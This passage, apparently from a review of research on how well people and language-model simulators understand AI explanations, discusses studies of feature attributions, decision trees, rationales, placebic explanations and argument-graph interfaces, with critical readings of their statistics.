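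But some of the difficulty comes from the explanations. If an applicant with an income of 36 lowers a debt of 14 to 13, the clerk's tree would approve the application, but the score is then exactly 10 and the system still refuses. Similarly, in the wine task, when simulated people who could see the tree moved an attribute across a cut-off, they changed the tree's answer in 61% of trials but the network's in only 33%. An explanation can agree with a system on 90% of ordinary cases and still put the boundary in the wrong place. Comparing the percentages for forward prediction and flipping is also misleading, because guessing gets 50% of forward predictions right and flipping has no such baseline.

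**Trees are harder to remember than weights.** On mushrooms, the tree group predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly with the tree on screen and 63.9% without it. On wine, its accuracy fell from 74.8% to 63.9%. The group with weights did about as well with or without them on screen. According to CoXAM, following a tree from memory requires several successful recalls in a row, whereas people can forget the exact weights and still have an impression of which way each attribute pushes the prediction. In the simulations, raising the recall threshold hurt the strategy based on this impression least. The mushroom results contradict the abstract's broader claim that trees are harder to "recall and apply". With the explanations on screen, people predicted 78.7% of outputs correctly with the tree and 65.6% with the weights.

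**The better explanation depends on the application.** When people worked from memory on the wine data, they scored 72.3% with weights and 63.9% with the tree. CoXAM attributes this to which strategies work best on each dataset. On wine, simulated people who went by impression were right 73% of the time, and those who calculated roughly were right 48% of the time. On mushrooms, rough calculation was right 63% of the time and impression 53%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also point to simpler causes. The mushroom data is less linear, which suits a tree, and the mushroom tree had two fewer endpoints to learn. Everyone in the study saw explanations from the start, so the results can't show how much trees or weights helped compared with no explanation.

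### CoAX, a model of people reading feature attributions

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, applied the same approach to explanations of single cases. Some people saw signed scores, with bars for and against an output, like income +40 and debt −24 in the loan table. Others saw importance scores, which keep only the positive scores and so hide evidence against the output. The researchers listened to 20 students think aloud and then tested 335 people on wine, income and forest data.

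CoAX treats most reading as a search through remembered cases, which carry more weight when they are recent and similar to the present one. The reading strategies differ in what the reader compares.

| Strategy | What the reader does | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Sums the evidence for and against each output | Best |
| Matching on what matters here | Recalls cases with similar values on this case's most important attributes | Usually second, but poor on wine |
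| Matching on the scores | Looks for patterns in the importance scores and ignores the values | Poor, and rare |
| Ignoring the explanation | Watches the same few attributes every time | Usually worst |

The third strategy fails because an attribute can be equally important whether its value is very high or very low. One student reasoned that a wine was type 1 whenever acidity mattered more than alcohol, whatever their levels. The last strategy was surprisingly common. CoAX assigned it to 22% to 35% of the sessions that showed importance scores. One student stopped using the scores after finding that the resulting predictions were still sometimes wrong.

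Nearly everyone shown signed scores added them up, and accuracy was high. But people can almost read the output off the bars, so their accuracy after the bars were removed is more informative.

| Data | Signed scores in view | Signed scores removed | Never saw an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 94.7% | 56.6% | 58.0% |
| Income | 85.8% | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Wine | 83.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% |

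On the forest data, people who had been almost perfect did no better than people who had never seen an explanation. The paper describes a lasting benefit from training with explanations, but its pairwise tests show no reliable difference between the last two columns on any of the three datasets. According to CoAX, performance fell because only 32% to 65% of people kept adding up the scores once they had to supply them from memory, while the rest went back to watching a few attributes.

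Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred these strategies by fitting each candidate to a block of 18 predictions and keeping the one that fitted best, so a person who switched strategies halfway, or used one not on the list, still received one of the labels. Random guessing was the best fit for about 14% of people. CoAX closely matched the groups' average accuracies, but for people who saw signed scores, two ordinary machine-learning models fitted individual answers better after a penalty for extra parameters. The close match on averages is therefore weak evidence that CoAX describes how people reason.

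### Language models that bypass the explanation

Language models are a much cheaper substitute for people, but a strong one may be good enough at the task to predict a system's outputs with little help from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, from September 2026, tested for this. Four language models acted as simulators, predicting the outputs of text classifiers that, for example, sorted biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment. In the fullest version, each simulator read 20 texts with the classifier's outputs and some explanations, then predicted the outputs for 20 new texts. As in Hase and Bansal's balanced test, the classifier was wrong on half the cases.

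In the most telling check, the simulator's prompt contained only the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. It still scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier's errors made up half the test cases, so a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of them (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%). Presumably different models often make the same errors.

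Other checks pointed the same way:

- Whatever the prompt contained, the simulators gave the same predictions 77% to 90% of the time.
- On one set of film reviews, they nearly always gave the correct label and matched the classifier only about half the time, as if they were doing the classifier's job.
- One explanation associated dentists with "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the same profession. The methods behind them both averaged 71.2% on a set of medical professions.
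- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where it disagreed, generally lowered its score.

The explanations themselves made little difference. For three of the simulators, concept-based explanations, like the dentist example, generally added 1 to 3 points. Written rationales did not reliably help any simulator, and feature attributions reliably helped only one. The fourth and weakest simulator did worse with most kinds of explanation. Gains were clearest where the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators rely on an explanation only when they can't easily do the task without it.

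Poché and colleagues tried to block this shortcut in ConSim, an earlier automated test published in 2025, by replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1". The September study found a second shortcut by testing a dummy explanation that only revealed which class was which, for instance that Class 0 was "surgeon". The dummy contained no information about how the classifier works, but it scored about 14 points higher than no explanation and 2 points higher than the best real method. When the class names were visible, the same dummy barely improved the score.

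ConSim's broad ranking of methods held up when the researchers repeated the evaluation, but it is less clear what the scores measure. With class names visible, the differences between methods are tiny, and with names hidden, a method can score well by revealing the labels. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may make better use of explanations, but they may also know the task even better. Keeping only questions on which the reader and the tested model disagree, as Hase and Potts do, guards against simulators answering from their own knowledge of the task. Adding a dummy explanation is an easy way to check whether a method's score comes from revealing the labels.

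### Attributions compared with rationales

In their June 2026 study, in which a language-model judge predicted models' answers about a passage, Hong and Roth also compared rationales with feature attributions put into words. They found the attributions by altering parts of the passage and measuring the effect on the model's answer, then reported the result using a template, as in "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The gains below are percentage-point increases in exactly correct predictions for Llama 3 across 1,204 pairs of questions, with two different judges.

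| Explanation | GPT-5-mini as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| The influential evidence, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Most influential word alone | −0.3 | −0.1 |

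Hong and Roth conclude that reasoning helps most and that whole sentences are the best form of attribution. In a control, sentences picked at random added only 4.5 points with the first judge, which suggests that the choice of sentence matters. But adding one word to a sentence removed half its value with that judge, which shouldn't happen, and the second judge found no such difference. When they read the influential sentence, the two judges agreed only 40% of the time on whether the model would answer the new question at all. Much of the ranking among attributions therefore seems to reflect how a particular judge reacts to the wording.

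A more basic problem is that the judge may not have had the passage. According to the paper's description of the method, the judge is given it, but the prompts printed in the appendix contain only the questions, the model's answer and the explanation. In the Office of Eastern Medicine example, without the reasoning, the judge predicted that the office was founded in 1890, which looks like a guess made without the passage. If so, an explanation that quotes or describes the passage would help by supplying missing text, much as the dummy explanation supplied missing class names.

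Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They trained a small model to imitate each of the larger ones, with or without explanations during training, and then tested it with the passage but no explanations. Training on the influential sentences changed accuracy by 1 point or less, while training on step-by-step reasoning added 15 points for Llama 3 and 3 for Mistral. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning is therefore better supported, but it may not come from insight into the particular model being imitated, since reasoning taken from another model helped the judge nearly as much.

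### What still needs people

Researchers can use a cognitive model to show that a particular lapse is enough to produce a pattern of errors, and to help choose the next experiment. CoAX, for example, predicts that showing more attributes will make a system harder to predict from memory but easier to predict when signed scores are shown. Bin Rawshan and colleagues treat such results as hypotheses for studies with real participants. The strategies in both models came from undergraduates reading about wine, mushrooms and similar topics. A loan officer with 20 years' experience may read an explanation in a way that neither model includes, and researchers would have to observe such people to find out.

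If a language model predicts better with an explanation that doesn't leak the answer or the labels, the explanation contains something a capable reader could use. If its predictions don't improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the language model may have ignored useful information. Neither result shows whether people would notice the information, remember it or misread it, and the judges in Hong and Roth's January paper often disagreed with people's own predictions.

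Researchers still use models in place of people. In November 2026, Sun used a trained model as a stand-in for human understanding and justified this by a positive correlation between such models' scores and people's evaluations of how useful explanations are. But in Hase and Bansal's tests, people's opinions of explanations did not track how well those people predicted a model's behavior. To justify the substitution, researchers would need to give people and simulators the same explanations and cases, and check whether the explanations that most improve the simulators' predictions also most improve people's.

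## What people say they understand, and what they can describe

A researcher can check the bank clerk's written description of the loan system against the system itself, but not the clerk's rating of their own understanding from 1 to 7. Suppose a description gets 25 points for each of four facts: income helps, debt hurts, debt counts double, and the score must exceed 10. A clerk who writes "you need a good income and not too much debt" gets 50 points, whether they rated their understanding 2 or 7.

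The score depends heavily on the list. The list is easy to write for the loan formula, but for most learned systems it has to come from someone's beliefs about the system, usually its designers'. Scorers also have to judge whether a vague sentence matches an item. People who dislike writing may leave out things they know.

### A game agent explained in four ways

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020), in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, asked 124 people to make sense of an agent that had learned a simple war game by trial and error over 30,000 games. The agent controls a tank and must attack an object in one of four quadrants each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. None of the participants studied computer science or had taken an AI course. Before each of 14 decisions, they predicted the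 agent's target, then saw what it attacked, along with the explanation given to their group.

| Group | Explanation after each decision |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Saliency maps | Heatmaps of how much the agent's expected points depended on each object's health, size and so on |
| Reward bars | For each possible target, the future points the agent expected to gain or lose, split into six types |
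| Both | All the bars, with heatmaps for each type of reward |

To draw a heatmap, the researchers switched one property of one object, for example from enemy to friend, and measured how much the agent's expected points changed. The reward bars show the decision more directly, because the agent adds up the bars for each target and attacks the target with the highest total.

At the end, participants described the agent's method in a few sentences. A description earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent behaves consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large and healthy targets. It also earned small bonuses for finer observations and lost a few points for misconceptions. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the answers and agreed 90% of the time, and one of them coded the rest.

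Only the group with both displays did reliably better than the group with neither, by about 23 points, judging from the published variances. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars outscored people who hadn't (p = 0.01), but the evidence for a similar effect from saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.09).

The displays may also have taught people different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight people who noticed that the agent expected to lose points for hitting friends, even when it was attacking an enemy, had also seen reward bars. This expectation was left over from training, when the agent sometimes attacked at random. Another 15 people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 of whom had seen saliency maps. But half of all participants saw saliency maps,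 so 10 out of 15 is close to what chance would produce.

People with reward bars reported more mental demand than people with saliency maps alone. People with both displays felt more time pressure than the separate effects of the two displays would predict. They also had four rows of heatmaps, while the saliency-only group had one, so the extra maps may account for some of the benefit and some of the burden.

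The extra information gave no overall advantage in prediction. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both displays predicted worst and people with neither predicted best. On two others, no group did better than picking a quadrant at random. Reward bars seemed to help with enemy tanks, which the agent attacked only when it had no other enemy to attack. None of the six reward types was for hitting a tank, which probably explains why people who had read the bars were less likely to expect the agent to attack one.

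One participant's mistake shows how a good description can lead to a bad prediction. This person had seen both displays and picked the wrong target, partly because they thought the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health). That idea was on the researchers' list and was worth 12.5 points. But this time the agent attacked the enemy with the least health, as a participant with no explanations had predicted. The agent only tended to prefer healthy targets, but the scoring gave credit for stating this as a general rule.

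### Better descriptions without better predictions

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, found a similar split with an enlarged game of tic-tac-toe, in which a player needs four in a row on a board of 36 squares. The agent scored each square by the difference between its estimated chances of winning and losing if it moved there. All 69 participants saw three charts of these scores. Thirty-four used the original version, and 35 used one that its developers had redesigned to suit people who solve problems in different ways. Participants most often mentioned two of the changes. One displayed exact win, loss and draw percentages when they pointed at a chart, and the other listed the five best-scoring options for the move the agent had just made.

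The agent's creator chose ten ideas to look for in what participants wrote and set the range of points for each. Participants earned 15 points for noticing that the agent ignored its opponent's moves, for example, and lost 15 for believing that it was learning. The redesigned version raised the average score from 109 to 129. With the redesign, the odds of noticing that the agent ignored its opponent were 4.6 times as high, and participants were less likely to call the agent random.

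This improvement is less certain than it looks. The p-value of 0.049 comes from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether the redesign helped, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.10. Participants also got credit every time they mentioned an idea during a two-hour session, so they could score higher by repeating a point. They could earn points both for saying that the agent picks high-scoring squares and for saying that it doesn't, presumably because the agent did both at different times.

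Participants also predicted 17 of the agent's moves. Hamid and colleagues measured how far off each prediction was by the agent's own scores:

prediction error = |score of the agent's square − score of the predicted square|

If the agent scored its own choice 0.60 and the participant's choice 0.55, the error is only 0.05, whereas counting right and wrong answers would treat this near miss like any other mistake. The average error was 0.126 with the redesigned version and 0.113 with the original (p = 0.09), so there is no sign that the redesign helped people predict the agent's choices, and it may have made their predictions slightly worse.

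The list of five options could have caused both results. It clearly shows that the agent chooses by its scores, which raises people's description scores. But the list is from the agent's previous move, and the opponent moves before the agent's next one. Before one move in the first game, the position had changed so much that the agent's next square was not on the list. Only 8 of the 35 people with the redesign predicted that square, compared with 20 of the 34 without it. On three other moves, the old list was still a good guide, and people with the redesign did better.

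*Loss in Value*, a 2025 follow-up by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues on the same data, argues that counting right and wrong answers hides most of these differences. In its plots, counting shows a difference on one of the 17 moves, while measuring the size of the error shows differences on six. That is hard to reconcile with the move just described, where 23% of one group and 59% of the other named the right square. Measuring the size of the error still makes sense in a game where several moves may be almost equally good.

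The redesign helped people describe the agent but did not help them predict its actions, and may have made their predictions worse, so measuring only one of the two would have been misleading. Hamid and colleagues suggest that people had learned facts about the agent but not the practised skill of working out its next move. They recommend testing prediction only when users need to predict what a system will do. For example, someone buying a self-driving car may need to know whether it will brake for a pedestrian, but not which route it will take.

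That is sensible advice for choosing a test, but it also means a high description score can't replace a prediction test when prediction matters. Researchers also shouldn't average the two into one "mental model score", since the average would have hidden the difference between them. Both game studies come from largely the same research group and mostly tested people at one university, so it is unclear how often description and prediction scores diverge elsewhere.

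### Rated understanding, before and after a test

People often feel they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, a term Rozenblit and Keil introduced in 2002. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feature attributions produce the same illusion about a learned system.

The system predicted the risk that borrowers on a fictional lending platform would default. It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and it used seven facts about each applicant. The attributions were Shapley values, the amounts that each fact adds to or subtracts from the average risk, 32%, to give an applicant's predicted risk. Having three or more dependents, for instance, lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Participants saw 16 applicants in a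 table that shaded facts red if they raised the risk and blue if they lowered it. They could load more applicants or invent their own.

Forty people took part with a moderator watching by video, and 107 took part alone online. They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they also understood the effects of particular values and how these interacted.

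| When they rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the system | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On the test, people placed each of six applicants in one of five risk bands and twice picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the online group averaged 2.66, while guessing would have given about 1.86.

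Writing an explanation lowered people's ratings of their own understanding only in the moderated group, which spent 10.9 minutes on it, compared with 6.7 in the online group. Taking the test did not significantly lower ratings in either group. People answered most of the questions wrongly without realizing it, and most of the online group lowered their ratings only after seeing the correct answers. In Kulesza and colleagues' music recommender study, people also became more confident without learning. People can similarly give higher ratings to diagrams they perform worse with.

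The size of the illusion is harder to establish. Someone who rates their understanding at 4 claims to know which features matter most, and could be right about that but still put an applicant in the wrong 20-point band. The final drop may partly be an ordinary reaction to a bad mark. Chromik and colleagues also had no group that took the test without seeing attributions. They can therefore show that attributions made people feel they understood more, by 0.42 points online, but not whether attributions improved their understanding.

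Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of where their mistakes came from. They scanned the columns for colours that stayed the same, took these as general rules, and then looked into any applicant who broke the pattern. Some copied that applicant into the simulator and changed one fact at a time.

This method would work well on the bank's formula, where a debt of 12 contributes −24 for every applicant. In a random forest, the effect of one fact can depend on the others. All six people realised this, but they often misjudged how much it mattered. One remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk but left out another feature that also had an effect. Some assumed that if two dependents lowered the risk, more would lower it further, and they called the system illogical when that didn't happen. They had read the individual cases correctly but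 couldn't tell which were typical.

### What readers add to an explanation

An accurate explanation can still leave people with false beliefs if they take it to cover more than it does. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study's two systems predicted whether someone was at high risk of a disease, and were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was true, so any false belief came from the reader.

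Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, related one, so the right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". One explanation was a bar chart of how much each feature mattered. Participants could use it to judge whether glucose was the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered it.

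| Explanation | Right about what it stated | Right about what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Map of how the output changes with two features | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The whole model, as an equation or a tree | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the study's regression coefficients. Guessing among the three answers would give 33%, so for every explanation except the counterfactual, people did worse than guessing on questions about what the explanation left unstated. People rated the map and the bar chart easiest to understand and were most accurate about what these two stated, but they were also the most misleading. People who were better at reading the stated information were no better at recognising what was missing.

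Among people who saw the bar chart or the whole model, those who drew a conclusion that it didn't support were more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't draw one. Xuan and colleagues call this overconfidence.

Some of these errors may have come from reasonable background knowledge, although the instructions asked people to judge by the explanation. Most people have heard that a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and a model trained on patients' records probably reflects that, so someone could reasonably have marked the statement as true. Such a guess is often right, but it is risky when someone is inspecting a system for faults, because a system that had learned the relationship backwards could produce exactly the same bar chart.

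### Explanations with nothing in them

If readers supply so much themselves, an explanation might satisfy them without informing them. Psychologists have called such explanations "placebic" since 1978, when Langer, Blank and Chanowitz published a study of how people respond to justifications that contain no information. Two papers from late 2025 compare placebic explanations from an AI agent with actionable ones, which contain information a person can use.

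In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people solved puzzles with an agent's help. Those who received actionable explanations scored significantly higher than those who received placebic ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were or in how much they thought the agent's explanations explained. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), by the same authors, again found better performance with actionable explanations and equivalent satisfaction with the agent in the two groups (p = 0.048). It concludes that such ratings depend on how well people do at the task, whichever explanations they receive.

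In the November paper, placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so these results do not prove that empty explanations please people. The questionnaires may not be sensitive enough to detect what an explanation contributes, which is an equally good reason not to rely on them. The puzzle scores also measure how well people learned to solve puzzles, and someone could improve at that by following good hints without understanding how the agent came up with them.

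In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tried a different kind of placebo, with language models as readers instead of people. A learned system forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and the readers had to judge the size of each forecast's error. Some readers also received a fluent written explanation of the forecast, and others received an explanation from a different week.

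| Explanation | Correct judgements | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither explanation reliably improved accuracy. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. The rise in confidence was statistically significant for explanations of the right week (p = 0.002) but fell just short of the usual threshold for explanations of the wrong week (p = 0.051), and both rises were small. The wrong-week explanations were also not really empty, since they described the same household and much of what they described may still have applied. The readers were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a person would notice that an explanation described the wrong week.

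## Diagrams compared with text

People read a written explanation one sentence at a time. They have to work out which statements support which, and remember the early ones while reading the later ones. Fluent prose makes that work easy to skip. A diagram can show the relations directly, which may make an argument easier to check. But two recent experiments on diagrams of AI reasoning measured only this checking, which is different from understanding the system that gave the answer.

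### When a diagram helps

Suppose the bank gives the clerk a chart instead of the loan formula. Income runs along the bottom, debt runs up the side, and a sloping line marks where debt equals (income − 10) ÷ 2. The system approves every applicant below the line. At an income of 40 the line is at 15, so a debt of 12 is below it and one of 16 is above. The clerk would have to multiply and subtract to learn this from the formula. The chart also makes it obvious that every extra 2,000 of income allows another 1,000 of debt, which the formula only implies.

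Someone else might draw the same system as a flow diagram, with arrows from "income" and "debt" to "score" and from "score" to "decision". The diagram is just as accurate, and a clerk can see from it that the system doesn't consider rent. But it doesn't help the clerk predict the decision for an applicant with an income of 37 and a debt of 14.

A diagram helps when its structure matches that of the reader's problem. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from a 1987 paper by Larkin and Simon. When the structures match, the reader can see what they would otherwise have to work out, and has less to remember. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (Delarue, Bertrand and Viard, 2024) cites similar results for drawings of networks. Dots joined by lines work better than a grid for following a path through a small network, while a grid works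 better for comparing networks whose links differ in strength.

### How a rationale becomes a graph

The program Graphionale presents a language model's rationale as an argument graph, in which boxes contain claims and arrows show which claims support or oppose others. Wang and colleagues introduce it with a puzzle about when someone could have gone to the park. The person was walking toward the Statue of Liberty from 5am to 6am and driving to a water park from 6am to 7am. We can complete the puzzle by assuming that the visit took place between 5am and 8am and that nobody saw the person from 7am to 8am.

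GPT-5.4 receives the puzzle and an answer, here 7am to 8am. It splits the argument for that answer into single claims and joins them with arrows that show support or objection.

| Claim | Arrow | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Walking toward the statue, 5am to 6am | objection | The visit was from 5am to 6am |
| Driving to the water park, 6am to 7am | objection | The visit was from 6am to 7am |
| Nobody saw the person, 7am to 8am | support | The visit was from 7am to 8am |
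| The visit was from 5am to 6am | objection | Answer: 7am to 8am |
| The visit was from 6am to 7am | objection | Answer: 7am to 8am |
| The visit was from 7am to 8am | support | Answer: 7am to 8am |

The model then shortens each claim to a few words, such as "5am–6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty". Readers can point at a box to see the full sentence, or hide whole branches. Ten people who tried an early version had found that boxes full of sentences felt like "reading the text again", and several wanted to see how the argument ruled out the other options.

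If the rationale left out the drive to the water park, the box for 6am to 7am would have no arrow against it, and a reader might notice the gap. A reader of the text version would have to go back to the puzzle to find that a fact was missing. But readers have to learn the graph's conventions. For example, the walk is an objection to the first time slot, which is itself an objection to the answer, so the walk counts in the answer's favour.

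Wang and colleagues checked the program's output by giving the model a wrong answer to argue for in a third of the puzzles. Two people inspected the results. Of the 60 rationales for wrong answers, half drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, 43% contained false evidence and 17% left out something essential. The 120 rationales for right answers had almost none of these faults, so the faults could alert a careful reader to a wrong answer.

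### Checking puzzles with a graph or with text

The main experiment had 204 participants, all recruited online in the US. Each person saw either graphs or text, and either verbal or visual puzzles, which made four groups of 46 to 57 people. GPT-5.4 wrote the text, which had headings and bullet points, from the argument graphs, so both versions contained the same claims.

The easy verbal puzzles were like the one about the park. In the hard ones, people had to put seven objects in order from a set of clues, or keep track of seven objects as their owners swapped them. The visual puzzles were Raven's matrices, in which a person picks the missing panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes.

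Everyone did 15 puzzles, 5 easy and 10 hard. For each one, they gave a first answer, read the rationale and gave a final answer. Five of the rationales, one on an easy puzzle and four on hard ones, argued for a wrong answer. The broadest of the paper's measures is appropriate trust:

appropriate trust = (right rationales accepted + wrong rationales rejected) ÷ all rationales

The table gives the difference that graphs made compared with text, in percentage points.

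| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong rationale (over-reliance) | −14.4 | −19.9 | not significant |
| Rejected a wrong rationale and chose the right answer | +12.7 | +18.2 | −23.3 |
| Rejected a right rationale | not significant | not significant | +18.6 |
| Appropriate trust | not significant | +5.7 (p = 0.064) | −16.5 |

On hard verbal puzzles, graphs made people much less likely to accept a bad argument, but on both easy and hard visual puzzles, the graphs made people's final answers worse. This reversal between verbal and visual puzzles was statistically significant on all four measures.

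Wang and colleagues say that graphs help with verbal puzzles only when the puzzles are hard. The evidence that graphs don't help with easy puzzles is weak, because each person saw just one wrong rationale on an easy puzzle, so the test of over-reliance there depends on a single answer per person.

The benefit of graphs on hard puzzles also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the ten hard rationales were wrong, so a fall of 19.9 points in over-reliance should by itself have raised appropriate trust by 0.4 × 19.9 = 8.0 points. It rose by only 5.7, so people with graphs must also have rejected correct rationales more often, by about (8.0 − 5.7) ÷ 0.6 = 3.8 points. If only one rationale in ten were wrong, the same two changes would give 0.1 × 19.9 − 0.9 × 3.8 = −1.4 points, and people would do slightly better with text. The 3.8 points could easily be chance, but a test in which 40%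 of the hard rationales are wrong still favours anything that makes people more suspicious.

Other results suggest that graphs made some people more suspicious in general. The participants had answered four questions about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Among those who enjoy it more, graphs reduced over-reliance more, but also led people to reject more correct rationales.

### Why the visual puzzles went wrong

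The argument graph is structured differently from a visual puzzle. A person solves one of Raven's matrices by comparing shapes across rows and columns, but the graph puts statements about those shapes in boxes away from the picture. Wang and colleagues told the model that "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87" was a good label for a box. The numbers stand for shades of grey, and someone looking at three grey shapes can't check them. Participants asked for colours and highlights on the picture itself, including 12 of the 44 people in the text group who commented.

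However, the text described the same shapes in words, and people did better with it. One possible reason is that the text group saw full sentences from the start, while the graph group saw short labels and had to point at a box to read more. The graph group may often not have done so, since they spent 28.2 seconds per visual puzzle, compared with 36.7 for the text group. The experiment compared arrows and short labels with full sentences in order, so it can't show which of these differences mattered, either on visual puzzles or for the improvement on verbal ones.

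On visual puzzles, people shown the graph clearly rejected more correct rationales and less often found the right answer when the rationale was wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, which replaced real checking and made flawed reasoning look credible. This fits the results only partly, because if this were the main effect, over-reliance should have shown the clearest change, and its change was not significant. It seems more likely that people got little out of the graph and were left with their own answers.

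On both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less. On a seven-point scale, people with graphs were 0.76 points less satisfied than people with text on verbal puzzles, where graphs helped, and 0.74 points more satisfied on visual puzzles, where graphs did harm. They found graphs more demanding on both. One participant who had done verbal puzzles wrote that "once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic" and stopped trusting the AI, which is unpleasant but is also how someone should react to finding a mistake. On the visual puzzles, people praised the graphs for breaking a complicated pattern into simple parts, which may be enjoyable to read even when it doesn't lead to the answer.

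### Checking arithmetic

Arithmetic suits a diagram better, because each number in a solution comes from a few earlier ones. One example in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. In a graph, boxes containing "10 tiles" and "6 inches" could lead to "5 feet", "20 tiles" and "6 inches" to "10 feet", and the two lengths to "50 square feet". If the last box contained 15 instead, the reader would only have to look at the two boxes before it to see that the solution had added the lengths instead of multiplying them.

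The study had 125 participants, all undergraduates at two US universities. Each participant saw solutions to ten school maths problems in one of four formats. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if not, picked the step they thought was wrong.

| Format | Correct judgements | Wrong step found | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
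| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Features other than the graph could explain part of the 12-point difference between the first row and the last. All three interactive formats put the problem beside the solution, summarised the problem's key facts and gave each quantity its own colour, and the text and graph versions also revealed one step at a time. Plain text had none of these features. Interactive text, which had all of them but no graph, accounts for 7 of the 12 points. The other 5 are a better estimate of what the graph itself added, but neither that difference nor any other difference in correct judgements among the three interactive formats was statistically significant.

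The percentages are also hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio so that each person would see nine types of error without getting tired, since a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions. Someone who marked everything wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average of any group, so a format could raise the score simply by making people more suspicious. Each person also saw only one correct solution, which gives very little evidence about whether a format led people to reject correct solutions, the main problem with graphs on Graphionale's visual puzzles.

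The results for finding the wrong step are more convincing, because the solutions had four to seven steps and guessing would usually fail. Every interactive format scored higher than plain text on this measure, and the graph scored 19 points higher.

The times don't support any conclusion. The average difference between the graph and plain text was about 7 seconds, individual times varied widely, and no two formats differed reliably. Zhou and colleagues also print the same overall test result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for correct judgements, for finding the wrong step and for time. Three different measures are very unlikely to produce the same result, so at least two of these are probably copying mistakes. The conclusions above depend on the comparisons between pairs of formats, which don't have this problem.

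In this study, the graph worked and people also liked it. They rated it highest for satisfaction and for helping them understand the solution, although they most often chose interactive text for studying maths in future. The graphs were probably easier to read than Graphionale's because they ran from left to right through a few steps and had no objections or rejected options. Of the people who used Graphionale on verbal puzzles, 17.5% complained about its branches.

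### Checking an argument and understanding the system

If a graph lists "debt 12" as support for approving a loan but the applicant's file shows a debt of 21, a clerk can reject the argument without learning anything about how the system decides.

In the Graphionale experiment, the researchers chose the answers, right or wrong, and GPT-5.4 wrote a case for each one. The graphs therefore can't show how the model arrived at an answer. The closing questionnaire asked people whether they understood "the internal reasoning process the AI used" to support its conclusion. A person who agreed might have followed the written argument perfectly, but the model wrote that argument to support an answer it had been given.

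The maths study has the same limit. Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert an existing set of solutions with planted errors into the four formats. A participant who caught every error would have learned nothing about the mistakes Claude makes when it solves problems itself.

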